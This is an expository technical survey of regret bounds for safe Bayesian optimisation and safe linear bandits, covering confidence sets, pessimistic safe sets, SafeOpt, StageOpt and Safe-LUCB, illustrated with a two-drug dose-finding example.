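# Regret bounds in safe Bayesian optimisation and bandits: how safety constraints slow learning

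## Regret, confidence sets and constraints that hold in every round

In a bandit problem, a learner picks an action in each of T rounds and receives a noisy reward. It has to find out which action is best while the rewards already count. According to *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019), Thompson proposed the model in the 1930s for a clinical trial comparing two treatments. In a safe bandit problem, every action must also satisfy a constraint that the learner does not fully know in advance. Safe Bayesian optimisation is the same problem with a more flexible model, which uses a probability distribution over functions instead of a formula with a few unknown coefficients. The theory of both measures how much reward a learner loses because it must avoid actions until the data show they are safe.

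Dose-finding will serve as a running example. Early cancer trials traditionally look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose with acceptable toxicity, and some designs also track efficacy. Suppose a doctor treats a long series of patients with a combination of two drugs, A and B. An action x is a pair of doses, and its reward is how well the treatment works. Its expected toxicity must stay below a fixed limit for every patient, though a single patient may still react badly to doses that satisfy the limit. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) gives toxicity limits of this kind as an example of a constraint that is uncertain and must hold in every round.

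### Regret

Write f(x) for the expected reward of action x, and x⋆ for the best safe action: the one with the highest expected reward among all actions that truly satisfy the constraint. The regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_{t=1..T} [ f(x⋆) − f(x_t) ].

Regret compares the learner with a doctor who knew everything from the start and gave x⋆ to every patient. The comparison excludes any combination that works better than x⋆ but breaks the toxicity limit. The formula uses expected rewards, so it leaves out lucky or unlucky noise, and many authors therefore call it "pseudo-regret". Analysts use regret to study the learner, but the learner never observes it.

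If R_T is sublinear in T, the average loss per round, R_T/T, tends to zero, whereas if R_T grows in proportion to T, the average loss stays constant. The exponent makes a large difference to how fast the average loss falls. With regret of exactly √T, the average loss after 10,000 rounds is 0.01, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. With regret of T^(2/3), it is about 0.046, and halving it takes eight times as many. The notation Õ gives orders of growth with logarithmic factors left out.

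### The linear model and its confidence set

Much of the exact theory concerns a linear model. In the notation of Hutchinson and colleagues, the learner plays x_t and observes

y_t = θᵀx_t + ε_t (the reward), z_t = aᵀx_t + η_t (the constraint feedback),

and every action must satisfy aᵀx_t ≤ b. The vectors θ and a have d entries and are unknown, while the limit b > 0 is known. In the example d = 2, and the two entries of a are the toxicities of drugs A and B per unit of dose. Actions have length at most 1, and θ and a have length at most S. The noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ. Some versions of the problem lack the second observation, z_t.

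The learner estimates θ by regularised least squares. With a constant λ ≥ 1, let

V_t = λI + Σ_{k<t} x_k x_kᵀ, θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_{k<t} x_k y_k.

V_t, the Gram matrix, records how thoroughly past actions have covered each direction. If the doctor has given a lot of drug A and little of B, V_t is large in the direction of A and small in that of B. It therefore also fixes the shape of the confidence set, the set of parameters that the data leave plausible:

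C_t = { v : √((v − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (v − θ̂_t)) ≤ β_t }.

This is an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow where the data are dense and long where they are thin. Its radius is

β_t = ρ √( d log((1 + (t−1)/λ)/δ) ) + √λ S,

and with probability at least 1 − δ it contains the true θ in all rounds at once. The same construction with z_t in place of y_t gives a confidence set for a. To cover both vectors together, one replaces δ by δ/2.

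The radius comes from a line of work to which Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, gave a short and self-contained proof. Textbook intervals for a fixed design do not apply here, because each action depends on the noise in earlier observations. The error θ̂_t − θ splits into a bias, −λV_t⁻¹θ, which accounts for the term √λ S, and a noise part, V_t⁻¹N_t with N_t = Σ_{k<t} x_k ε_k. Take ρ = 1 for simplicity. For any fixed vector u, the quantity

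exp( uᵀN_t − ½ uᵀ(V_t − λI)u )

has expectation at most 1, whatever rule the learner uses to pick its actions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues average this over a normally distributed u, which leaves an expression in N_tᵀV_t⁻¹N_t and the determinant of V_t. Markov's inequality then shows that, except with probability δ,

N_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ N_t ≤ 2 log( √(det V_t / det λI) / δ ),

and a stopping-time argument extends the bound from one round to all of them. The determinant of a d×d matrix of this kind grows at most like the d-th power of t, hence the √(d log t) in the radius.

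### Optimism and the √T rate without constraints

The width of an action x is w_t(x) = √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the predicted reward for x under any plausible parameter is within β_t w_t(x) of the estimate θ̂_tᵀx. The width is small for actions similar to those the learner has already tried.

Optimism means choosing the action with the highest reward under the most favourable plausible parameter. The learner finds the pair (x_t, θ̃_t), with θ̃_t in C_t, that maximises θ̃_tᵀx_t. This amounts to maximising θ̂_tᵀx + β_t w_t(x), the estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The chosen action either earns a high reward or, if the optimistic guess was wrong, gives the learner information where the error lay.

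Suppose for the moment that there is no unknown constraint. Since θ itself lies in C_t and x⋆ is among the available actions, the optimistic value is at least the true optimum: θ̃_tᵀx_t ≥ θᵀx⋆. The loss in round t therefore satisfies

θᵀx⋆ − θᵀx_t ≤ (θ̃_t − θ)ᵀx_t = (θ̃_t − θ̂_t)ᵀx_t + (θ̂_t − θ)ᵀx_t ≤ 2β_t w_t(x_t).

A learner thus loses much only when it plays an action of large width, and it cannot do so often. Playing x_t adds x_t x_tᵀ to the Gram matrix, which multiplies the determinant by a factor that depends on the width alone:

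det V_{t+1} = det V_t · (1 + w_t(x_t)²).

Over T rounds the product of these factors equals det V_{T+1} / det λI. The trace of V_{T+1} is at most λd + T, so its determinant is at most (λ + T/d)^d. Taking logarithms, and using u ≤ 2 log(1 + u) for u between 0 and 1, gives

Σ_{t=1..T} w_t(x_t)² ≤ 2d log(1 + T/(λd)).

For two drugs, λ = 1 and 10,000 patients, the right-hand side is about 34. However the learner behaves, the squared widths of 10,000 actions add up to no more than that. One more use of Cauchy–Schwarz turns the sum of squares into a bound on the sum:

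R_T ≤ 2β_T √( T · Σ w_t(x_t)² ) ≤ 2β_T √( 2dT log(1 + T/(λd)) ).

The radius β_T and the sum of squared widths each contribute a factor of √d, so the regret is Õ(d√T). This matches known lower bounds for the unconstrained problem up to logarithmic factors. The rule's joint maximisation over actions and parameters is NP-hard in general. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reduce the computation by recomputing the action only when the determinant has doubled, which happens about log T times, and the regret bound stays almost the same.

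### Gaussian processes as the nonlinear counterpart

Linearity is a strong assumption about drugs. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* that the efficacy of some targeted cancer therapies rises with the dose and then levels off. A Gaussian process models a function while assuming only a degree of smoothness. It treats the values f(x) at any finite set of points as jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, which determines how quickly the function can vary. A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), under which points much closer together than the length scale ℓ have almost equal values.

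After t noisy observations with noise variance σ², the model has a mean and a variance at every point in closed form:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x).

Here y lists the observations, k_t(x) lists the covariances between x and the points already tried, and K_t is the covariance matrix of those points. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed the optimistic rule for this model, which they called GP-UCB: play the x that maximises μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x). Their proof follows the linear one step for step. The loss in a round is at most 2β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t), and the predictive variances σ_{t−1}²(x_t) have a bounded sum because the observations can only reveal so much. The information that T observations carry about f equals ½ Σ log(1 + σ_{t−1}²(x_t)/σ²). Its largest possible value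 is the maximum information gain,

γ_T = max over sets A of T points of ½ log det(I + K_A/σ²),

where K_A is the covariance matrix of the points in A. The sum of the variances is then at most a constant times γ_T, and the regret at most a constant times β_T √(Tγ_T).

The two arguments coincide when the kernel is linear, k(x, x′) = xᵀx′. With λ = σ², the ratio σ_{t−1}²(x)/σ² equals the squared width w_t(x)², and γ_T is half the logarithm of the largest determinant ratio, which is of order d log T. So γ_T serves as the dimension for functions that have no finite number of coefficients. For other kernels, γ_T may grow much faster with T, and a regret bound is complete only with a bound on γ_T for that kernel.

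The size of β_T depends on the assumptions about f. If f is a random draw from the Gaussian process over a finite set of actions, β_T grows only logarithmically, and the regret is Õ(√(γ_T T)). The other common assumption is that f is a fixed function with a bounded norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which limits its roughness. Srinivas and colleagues then need a radius of order √γ_T, which makes the bound Õ(γ_T √T). This bound is the counterpart of d√T, with one factor of √γ_T from the radius and one from the sum. Neither assumption implies the other, because a random draw from the process almost surely has infinite RKHS norm.

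Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed a factor of (log T)^(3/2) from the leading term of the second bound but kept its form. The bound in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) still multiplies √T by the square roots of two information gains. A different algorithm from 2013 reaches Õ(√(γ_T T)) for fixed functions, according to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020). The extra √γ_T in GP-UCB's bound therefore comes from GP-UCB or its analysis, not from a safety constraint.

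### The pessimistic set

Now bring back the unknown constraint. A learner that must be safe in every round can only play actions that satisfy the constraint under every plausible value of a. These form the pessimistic set:

{ x : âₜᵀx + β_t w_t(x) ≤ b },

where âₜ is the least-squares estimate of a. The bonus for uncertainty has become a penalty. Whenever the true a lies in its confidence set, every action in the pessimistic set is truly safe, so a learner that stays inside it obeys the limit in all rounds with high probability. For b > 0 the set always contains x = 0, the empty dose, because an action of length zero has width zero. For Gaussian processes one replaces âₜᵀx and w_t(x) by the posterior mean and standard deviation of the constraint function.

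The set can leave out the best safe action. Suppose the doses of drugs A and B each range from 0 to 1, with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical. If the true toxicities are a = (1, 1) and the limit is b = 1, the safe combinations fill the triangle under the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the efficacies are θ = (1, 2), the best safe action is the top corner, a full dose of B and no A, with reward 2.

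Suppose the doctor has mostly used drug A so far. The estimate of a is exactly right, but the confidence ellipse extends 0.1 to either side for the toxicity of A and 0.5 for that of B. The pessimistic set then reaches 1/1.1, about 0.91, on the horizontal axis but only 1/1.5, about 0.67, on the vertical axis, and a slightly bulging curve joins the two points. The corner (0, 1) lies well outside the set. The best action inside it is (0, 0.67), with reward 1.33, so each patient loses 0.67 against the best safe treatment even if the doctor knows the efficacies perfectly. If the ellipse never shrank in the direction of B, that loss would recur for every patient and the regret would grow linearly.

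The exclusion arises naturally when x⋆ lies exactly on the limit, so that aᵀx⋆ = b. Since a itself is plausible, the worst plausible toxicity of x⋆ is at least b. It equals b only if a gives x⋆ the highest toxicity of any point in the ellipsoid. Otherwise it exceeds b, and x⋆ is excluded.

The unconstrained proof fails only at the inequality θ̃_tᵀx_t ≥ θᵀx⋆, which requires that the learner be able to choose x⋆. With safety constraints, the learner is confined to the pessimistic set, which may not contain x⋆. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, call the resulting extra term the regret of safety. The rest of the proof, including the bound on the sum of squared widths, still holds because it applies to any sequence of actions.

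### Other kinds of constraint

Bandit research uses several kinds of constraint, and most are more lenient than a round-wise constraint, which the action in every round must satisfy. In "bandits with knapsacks", each action uses up a random amount of a fixed budget, and the run ends when the budget runs out. A hospital with a limited stock of a drug faces this problem, and it can use a lot of the drug on one patient and less on the next.

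Shen and colleagues apply a cumulative constraint to dose-finding. Their algorithm, SEEDA, maximises total efficacy over n patients while keeping the average toxicity over the whole trial under a threshold with high probability. It starts by giving every dose once, including the toxic ones. It then keeps each safe dose available with high probability and drops an unsafe one only when there is enough evidence against it, which is close to the opposite of a pessimistic set. For a fixed error probability, the expected number of patients on unsafe doses stays below a constant however long the trial runs, whereas a round-wise constraint would allow no patients on unsafe doses.

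Conservative bandits compare the learner with a baseline policy. In the usual version, the learner's accumulated reward must never fall below a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned. When the learner plays safe, it builds up a surplus that lets it explore later. Amani and colleagues observe that in both the budget and the baseline problem the permitted actions depend on the history of the run, whereas a round-wise limit stays the same in every round. A stricter baseline version requires the reward of every round to stay close to the baseline's.

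Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, take an intermediate position. In each round, their learner picks a policy, which is a probability distribution over actions, and the policy's expected cost must stay below the threshold. A coin flip between no dose and a dose with one and a half times the permitted toxicity would satisfy this constraint, although half of the patients would receive a dose over the limit. The constraint applies to each round separately, so low costs in earlier rounds cannot offset a higher one later. This is why the method carries over to constraints on single actions.

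### Conventions

From here on the learner maximises rewards. Amani and colleagues minimise losses instead, and a change of sign translates their results. The symbol β_t always denotes the radius of the confidence set, although Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues and Srinivas and colleagues write β_t for its square. Four more letters have fixed meanings:

- Δ, the safety gap, is b − aᵀx⋆, the distance between the constraint's value at the best safe action and its limit. The constraint is tight when Δ = 0.
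- s, the slack, is b − aᵀx₀ for an action x₀ that the learner knows to be safe from the start.
- r, the shrinkage, is the radius of the ball that must fit inside the feasible set around a point for that point to survive when one shrinks the set.
- g, the direction gap, is the difference in reward between the best safe action and the best safe action that points in any other direction.

In the two-drug example, Δ = 0, and s = 1 when the known safe action is the empty dose. The direction gap g is also zero, because replacing a small enough part of a full dose of B with A gives a reward arbitrarily close to 2. If patients could not take the two drugs together, the best alternative would be a full dose of A, with reward 1, and g would be 1.

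Notation differs between papers. Amani and colleagues use Δ for the safety gap, as here. Hutchinson and colleagues use Δ for the direction gap, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use it for a gap in reward between the best action and the others. Pacchiano and colleagues write the slack as τ − c₀, the threshold minus the cost of the known safe action.

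## Safe Bayesian optimisation before regret bounds, 2015 to 2018

The earliest work on safe Bayesian optimisation studied how quickly a learner can find a good safe action, and ignored the reward lost along the way. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the problem and an algorithm, SafeOpt. The constraint applies to the reward itself, so every action must satisfy f(x_t) ≥ h for a known threshold h. One application is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a bad choice of electrodes is often painful and harms rehabilitation. The threshold is a lower limit here, so the slack of a known safe action x₀ is s = f(x₀) − h.

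### How SafeOpt chooses an action

SafeOpt works on a finite set D of actions and models f as a Gaussian process. The learner needs a seed set S₀ of actions known to be safe, because otherwise it could not safely take its first action. It also needs a bound B on the squared RKHS norm of f and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d is a distance between actions.

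In each round the Gaussian process gives an interval μ_{t−1}(x) ± β_t σ_{t−1}(x) for every action. SafeOpt intersects this interval with those from all earlier rounds, so the bounds can only tighten. Write ℓ_t(x) for the lower end, u_t(x) for the upper end and w_t(x) for the difference between them. The safe set then grows outwards from actions with a high lower bound:

S_t = { x′ : ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S_{t−1} }.

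S_t is a pessimistic set, which the learner extends to actions it has never tried by using the Lipschitz constant L. For example, if L = 1 and some action almost certainly earns at least h + 1, then every action within distance 1 of it is almost certainly safe too.

SafeOpt evaluates only potential maximisers and potential expanders in S_t. A potential maximiser is an action whose upper bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound in S_t, so it could still be the best action there. A potential expander is an action x for which some x′ outside S_t satisfies u_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, so a good enough result at x would prove x′ safe. Among these actions, SafeOpt plays the one with the greatest width w_t(x).

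The expanders distinguish SafeOpt from the obvious adaptation of GP-UCB, which plays the action in S_t with the highest upper bound. That rule may never evaluate a poor action at the edge of the safe set, even when a better region lies just beyond it.

### The reachable set and the problem of gaps

Even a perfect learner may be unable to find the best safe action. Suppose a stimulator has one dial that runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is h = 0, and L = 1. The response f(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2, falls to −1 at x = 5, rises to 3 at x = 9 and ends at 2, always with slope 1 or −1. The settings from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 are safe, but the learner knows only that x = 1 is safe.

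With exact measurements, f(1) = 1 proves that all settings from 0 to 2 are safe. Then f(2) = 2 proves that all settings up to 4 are safe. At 4 the response is 0, which proves nothing about higher settings, so the expansion ends.

Real measurements are noisy, so Sui and colleagues define what a learner can prove if it knows f only to within ε. One step of expansion from a set S gives

R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S }.

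Repeating this step from S₀ until nothing changes gives the reachable safe set, R̄_ε(S₀). In the example with ε = 0.5, it runs from 0.5 to 3.5. With ε = 1, it contains only the seed, because the error uses up the seed's entire slack. The benchmark for SafeOpt is f*_ε, the highest reward in the reachable set, which is 2 when ε = 0.5.

The global safe optimum is 3, at x = 9, but no safe algorithm is guaranteed to reach it from this seed. Suppose a function f′ agrees with f up to 4 and then keeps falling with slope −1. Both functions have Lipschitz constant 1, and a learner cannot distinguish them using measurements between 0 and 4. Under f′ every setting above 4 is unsafe, so a learner that is safe with probability at least 1 − δ stays at or below 4 with at least that probability. It behaves the same way under f until it first goes above 4, so under f it also stays in the first interval with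 probability at least 1 − δ. In that case it loses at least 1 in every round compared with x = 9, so its regret after T rounds is at least T.

This linear regret does not measure the algorithm's quality, so the fair comparison is with the best reachable action. In *BOATS*, Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) use SafeOpt to control pulsations in gas-turbine combustors. They note that the safety constraint may keep SafeOpt from the global optimum, and they aim for the best settings reachable from their initial safe set. The convergence theorem in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still uses the reachable set as its benchmark.

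The first geometric condition on safe learning is thus connectedness, meaning that safe actions must link the seed to the optimum. Because observations are noisy, the actions along this link must also be safe by some margin. If the two intervals in the example met at a point where f was 0.3, a learner with ε = 0.5 would still stop before reaching it.

The two-drug problem avoids gaps because its constraint is linear. The safe combinations form a convex set that contains the empty dose, so every point on the line from the empty dose to a safe combination is also safe. Knowing more about the function can also help. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) assume that the learner can learn the constraint everywhere by sampling the seed set, which for a linear constraint requires only about d suitable actions. In robot learning,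 *GoSafe* (2021) finds disconnected safe regions by running experiments that the learner can interrupt.

### How many evaluations SafeOpt needs

The main theorem of Sui and colleagues assumes bounded noise and a squared radius of β_t² = 2B + 300γ_t log³(t/δ). Let t* be the smallest whole number satisfying

t* / (β_{t*}² γ_{t*}) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C₁ = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²).

Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of actions that the learner could reach with exact measurements. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that SafeOpt plays is safe, and from round t* onwards

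f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε,

where x̂_t is the action in S_t with the highest lower bound. The algorithm itself never uses ε. A user can choose it as a stopping rule and end the search once every maximiser and expander has width at most ε.

The proof divides the run into stages during which S_t stays the same. Within a stage the largest width among the candidates can only fall. After n evaluations in a stage, n times its square is therefore at most the sum of all the squared widths so far, and the information-gain argument bounds that sum by C₁β_t²γ_t. Hence

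w_t(x_t) ≤ √( C₁ β_t² γ_t / n ),

and about C₁β_t²γ_t/ε² evaluations bring every candidate's width down to ε.

At that point either S_t grows or it already contains the whole ε-reachable set. Suppose S_t has not grown, but some x in S_t satisfies f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for an x′ outside S_t. Then x is an expander, because its upper bound is at least f(x). Its confidence interval has width at most ε, so its lower bound is at least f(x) − ε. This is enough to certify x′ as safe, which contradicts the assumption that x′ lies outside S_t. Each growth adds at least one action, so S_t can grow at most |R̄₀(S₀)| times. Multiplying the number of stages by the length of a stage gives t*.

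Halving ε therefore roughly quadruples the number of evaluations. The radius contributes another factor of γ_t, which makes t* proportional to γ_t²|R̄₀(S₀)|/ε² up to logarithms. t* depends on the size of the reachable set partly because the proof allows for each stage adding only one action. Using a dial with ten times as many settings makes |R̄₀(S₀)| about ten times larger, even though f is the same and one good measurement may certify many settings at once.

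SafeOpt can also certify an action as safe without the Lipschitz constant when that action's own lower bound is at least h. Sui and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for a rule that accepts either kind of evidence, but with |D|, the total number of actions, in place of |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1. This bound is worse, although the algorithm is more aggressive and may expand the safe set faster in practice.

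### Separate constraints and StageOpt

A robot's controller may follow a path accurately and still overshoot or exceed its input limits, so requiring a minimum reward does not ensure safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to several constraints g_i(x) ≥ 0 that are separate from the reward, and applied it to tuning a flying quadrotor. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) also kept the constraints separate, with thresholds g_i(x) ≥ h_i, but its algorithm, StageOpt, works in two separate stages, first enlarging the safe set and then looking for a high reward inside it.

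In the first stage, StageOpt considers only expanders and plays the one whose safety value is most uncertain. This stage can end when every expander has width below ε. In the second stage, StageOpt plays GP-UCB within the safe set. An algorithm that mixes the two tasks has to compare uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about reward, even if one is a temperature and the other a gripping force. StageOpt avoids this comparison by separating the tasks, so a doctor, for example, can ask a patient only about comfort in the first stage and measure the benefit of treatment later.

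The paper gives a theorem for each stage. The first has the same form as the SafeOpt theorem. With n constraints, t* is the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β_{t*}² γ_{nt*}) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²,

where β_t = B + σ√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))). With probability at least 1 − δ, all actions are safe and, after at most t* evaluations, the ε-reachable set has been fully certified.

The second theorem concerns accuracy ζ in the reward. Let Y be the smallest whole number for which

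(4√2/√Y) · ( B√γ_Y + σ√(2γ_Y(γ_Y + 1 + log(1/δ))) ) ≤ ζ.

After Y further evaluations, again with probability at least 1 − δ, StageOpt has evaluated an action whose reward is within ζ of the best in the region from stage one. Up to logarithmic factors, Y grows like γ_Y²/ζ², with no factor for the size of the region. The proof bounds the average regret in the second stage by the left-hand side, which implies that at least one of the Y actions was good enough. It does not show which one, whereas the SafeOpt theorem gives its guarantee for a specific action, x̂_t.

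The newer radius, which comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan's analysis of GP-UCB, greatly reduces t*. With one constraint, 100 reachable actions, ε = 0.1, B = 1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and γ_t held at 30 for simplicity, t* is about 200 trillion with the 2015 radius and about 1.7 million with the 2018 radius. Nearly all of the difference is due to the confidence bound. Both figures are far above the number of evaluations in the experiments.

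### The experiments

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a 50 × 50 grid, running it for 100 rounds from each of 100 random safe seeds per function. They compared it with ordinary GP-UCB and with Safe-UCB, which restricts GP-UCB to S_t. They reported "regret" as the gap between the best reachable reward and the best reward found so far. SafeOpt had a smaller average gap than Safe-UCB, which sometimes failed to expand past poor actions at the boundary. GP-UCB had a negative gap because it crossed unsafe regions to reach better ones.

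Their second test used MovieLens-100k, a dataset of ratings by 943 people for 1,682 films. The threshold was the mean rating, and the algorithms could recommend only films that the person had rated. For one person, SafeOpt, Safe-UCB and GP-UCB all started from *Return of the Jedi*. The first four recommendations of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB all scored above the threshold, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt explored slightly more of the reachable set than Safe-UCB.

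The third test used measurements of muscle activity in rats with spinal injuries, from 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. GP-UCB soon chose unsafe configurations, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored much of the reachable set safely. The configurations they tried produced almost the same average response, so SafeOpt's additional exploration brought no clear gain in reward over the run. The experiments are weak evidence for the safety theorem because Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, infer from the paper's description that the experiments used a heuristic instead of the theoretical radius.

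Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on 30 combinations of reward and safety functions drawn on a 25 × 25 grid, running 100 rounds from each of 10 seeds. Some runs had one safety function and others three. The first stage ended when the safe region had stopped growing for 10 rounds, or after 80 rounds at the latest. StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good action sooner. Reward was again measured by the best action so far, which leaves out the reward lost on all the other actions.

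The same paper reports 564 stimulation trials over ten weeks with one tetraplegic patient, who performed a grip task. A version of StageOpt that learns from preferences chose the patterns on a 32-channel electrode array. It tried no unsafe pattern, and after 300 to 400 trials the physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region. After about 400 trials, its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. Part of the improvement could have come from recovery or practice, because there was only one patient and no control. The model assumes that the patient's response to stimulation does not change over time.

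### Why a near-optimal action does not imply low regret

Low regret implies that the learner has played a good action. If the average loss over T rounds is at most ζ, the loss in at least one round is at most ζ. The second StageOpt theorem uses this argument. However, a learner can find a good action and still have high regret. If it sets the dial to 2 once and to 0 in every other round, it has found the best reachable setting but loses 2(T − 1) in total.

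SafeOpt's guarantee concerns the recommendation x̂_t, while regret depends on the actions x_t that the learner plays. Those may be expanders, which can add a lot of regret. In SafeOpt's original setting, L usually overstates how steeply f falls towards the edge of the safe region, so only actions near the edge can help certify new actions as safe. Their rewards lie close to h, the lowest that the constraint permits. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and β_t = 2. Measuring one such action to a width of 0.1, without using data from neighbouring actions, takes 400 evaluations. If the best reachable reward exceeds h by 2, those evaluations add about 800 to the regret.

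When the safety constraint is separate from the reward, expanders can have any reward. In the two-drug example, a full dose of A alone earns at most 1, against 2 for a full dose of B. StageOpt would still treat patients with large doses of A to find out how much of it is safe, even if efficacy data had already ruled A out. Each of those patients would lose at least 1. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) calls this kind of expansion "purely explorative" and notes that it may require many highly suboptimal actions.

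Some of the evaluations SafeOpt uses for expansion are avoidable. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes SafeOpt's expansion as "undirected" and contrasts it with GoOSE, an algorithm from 2019. In GoOSE, an ordinary optimiser proposes an action, and the algorithm evaluates expanders only if the action's safety is still uncertain. If the optimiser did not propose using drug A, GoOSE would not test large doses of A just to expand the safe set.

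Stopping the search does not turn SafeOpt's theorem into a sublinear regret bound either. A learner that stops at a fixed accuracy ε and then always plays x̂_t may lose up to ε in every remaining round, so its regret can still grow in proportion to T. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the search, and each round of the search may lose a lot. Bounding regret requires controlling both losses. Amani and colleagues gave the first sublinear bound for Gaussian-process models with unknown safety constraints only in 2020.

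## The first regret bound under a tight constraint: T^(2/3), 2019

Amani and colleagues proved a sublinear regret bound for linear models a year earlier, in the 2019 paper that introduced the regret of safety. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues wrote in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) that, to their knowledge, this was the first regret guarantee for a bandit algorithm with a safety constraint in every round. The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first plays random actions known to be safe, then chooses optimistically within the pessimistic set. Its regret is Õ(T^(2/3)) when the constraint is tight, and Õ(√T) when the best safe action lies below the limit by a known margin.

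This simple plan works because the model is linear. From enough measurements of small doses, the learner can work out how toxic large doses are. Unlike SafeOpt, it can therefore locate the edge of the safe set without going near it.

### A constraint that the learner never measures

Amani and colleagues write the expected loss of an action x as μᵀx and require every action to satisfy

μᵀBx ≤ c.

The learner knows the d×d matrix B and the limit c > 0, but not the vector μ. In the earlier notation, the reward is f(x) = −μᵀx, with θ = −μ, a = Bᵀμ and b = c. After each action the learner observes a noisy loss, but never the constraint's value. It can still learn about the constraint from the losses, because both depend on μ.

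The motivating application is a power grid whose operator manages customers' demand to reduce costs. The operator does not know how customers will respond, and their response affects both the cost and the load on the grid.

For the two drugs, the assumption means that the doctor knows how toxicity relates to efficacy. The efficacies were (1, 2) and the toxicities (1, 1), so drug A is as toxic as it is effective, and drug B is half as toxic as it is effective. Knowing these ratios, the doctor could set the matrix B to be diagonal with entries −1 and −½, and infer toxicity from how well the treatment works. This is a strong assumption about drugs, but it lets us continue the example.

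Without constraint feedback, the learner may learn nothing about an action's safety, however often it plays that action. Playing x provides information about μ in the direction of x, but the safety of x depends on μ in the direction of Bx. For example, if B rotates every vector by a right angle, playing (1, 0) provides information about the first entry of μ, but the action's constraint value is the second entry.

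The other assumptions are standard. The actions form a convex set D₀ with the origin in its interior, no action is longer than L, μ has length at most S, and expected rewards lie between −1 and 1. The two-drug example violates two of these assumptions, since the origin is a corner of its action set and some rewards exceed 1. Neither violation matters much, because the proof requires only known safe actions that cover every direction, and dividing all rewards by 3 would bring them into range.

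### The two phases of Safe-LUCB

In the pure exploration phase, the learner draws T′ actions uniformly at random from

D_w = { x in D₀ : ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S }.

These actions are safe whatever μ is, because μᵀBx ≤ S‖Bx‖ ≤ c. If the doctor knows that μ has length at most 2.5, D_w contains doses of A up to 0.4, doses of B up to 0.8, and the combinations under a curve joining those two points. A random combination from this set earns about 0.85 on average. A full dose of B earns 2, so each exploratory patient loses about 1.15 on average.

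In the remaining rounds, the learner computes the least-squares estimate μ̂_t and the confidence set C_t from all the data so far, including those from the exploration phase. The pessimistic set is

P_t = { x in D₀ : μ̂_tᵀBx + β_t w_t(Bx) ≤ c },

where w_t(Bx) is the width of the vector Bx. From all actions x in P_t and all parameters v in C_t, the learner picks the pair (x_t, μ̃_t) with the highest value of −vᵀx. It thus judges the same unknown vector in two ways, assuming the worst plausible μ when it checks safety and the best plausible μ when it predicts reward.

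A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper by Amani and colleagues, pointed out that Safe-LUCB's two phases closely resemble StageOpt's. The difference is that StageOpt picks exploratory actions based on how uncertain their outcomes are, while Safe-LUCB picks them at random and fixes their number in advance.

Random actions guarantee that the data cover every direction. Let λ₋ be the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ] for a random action x from D_w. This is the amount that one such action adds, on average, to the Gram matrix V_t in the direction it covers least. After T′ actions, one would expect at least λ₋T′ in every direction. A matrix version of the Chernoff inequality limits the probability of getting less than half of that to

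d · exp( −λ₋T′ / (8L²) ).

So if T′ is at least (8L²/λ₋) log(d/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the smallest eigenvalue of V_t is at least λ + λ₋T′/2 at the end of the phase. Later actions can only increase it. This in turn limits the width of every vector u in all later rounds:

w_t(u) ≤ ‖u‖ / √(λ + λ₋T′/2).

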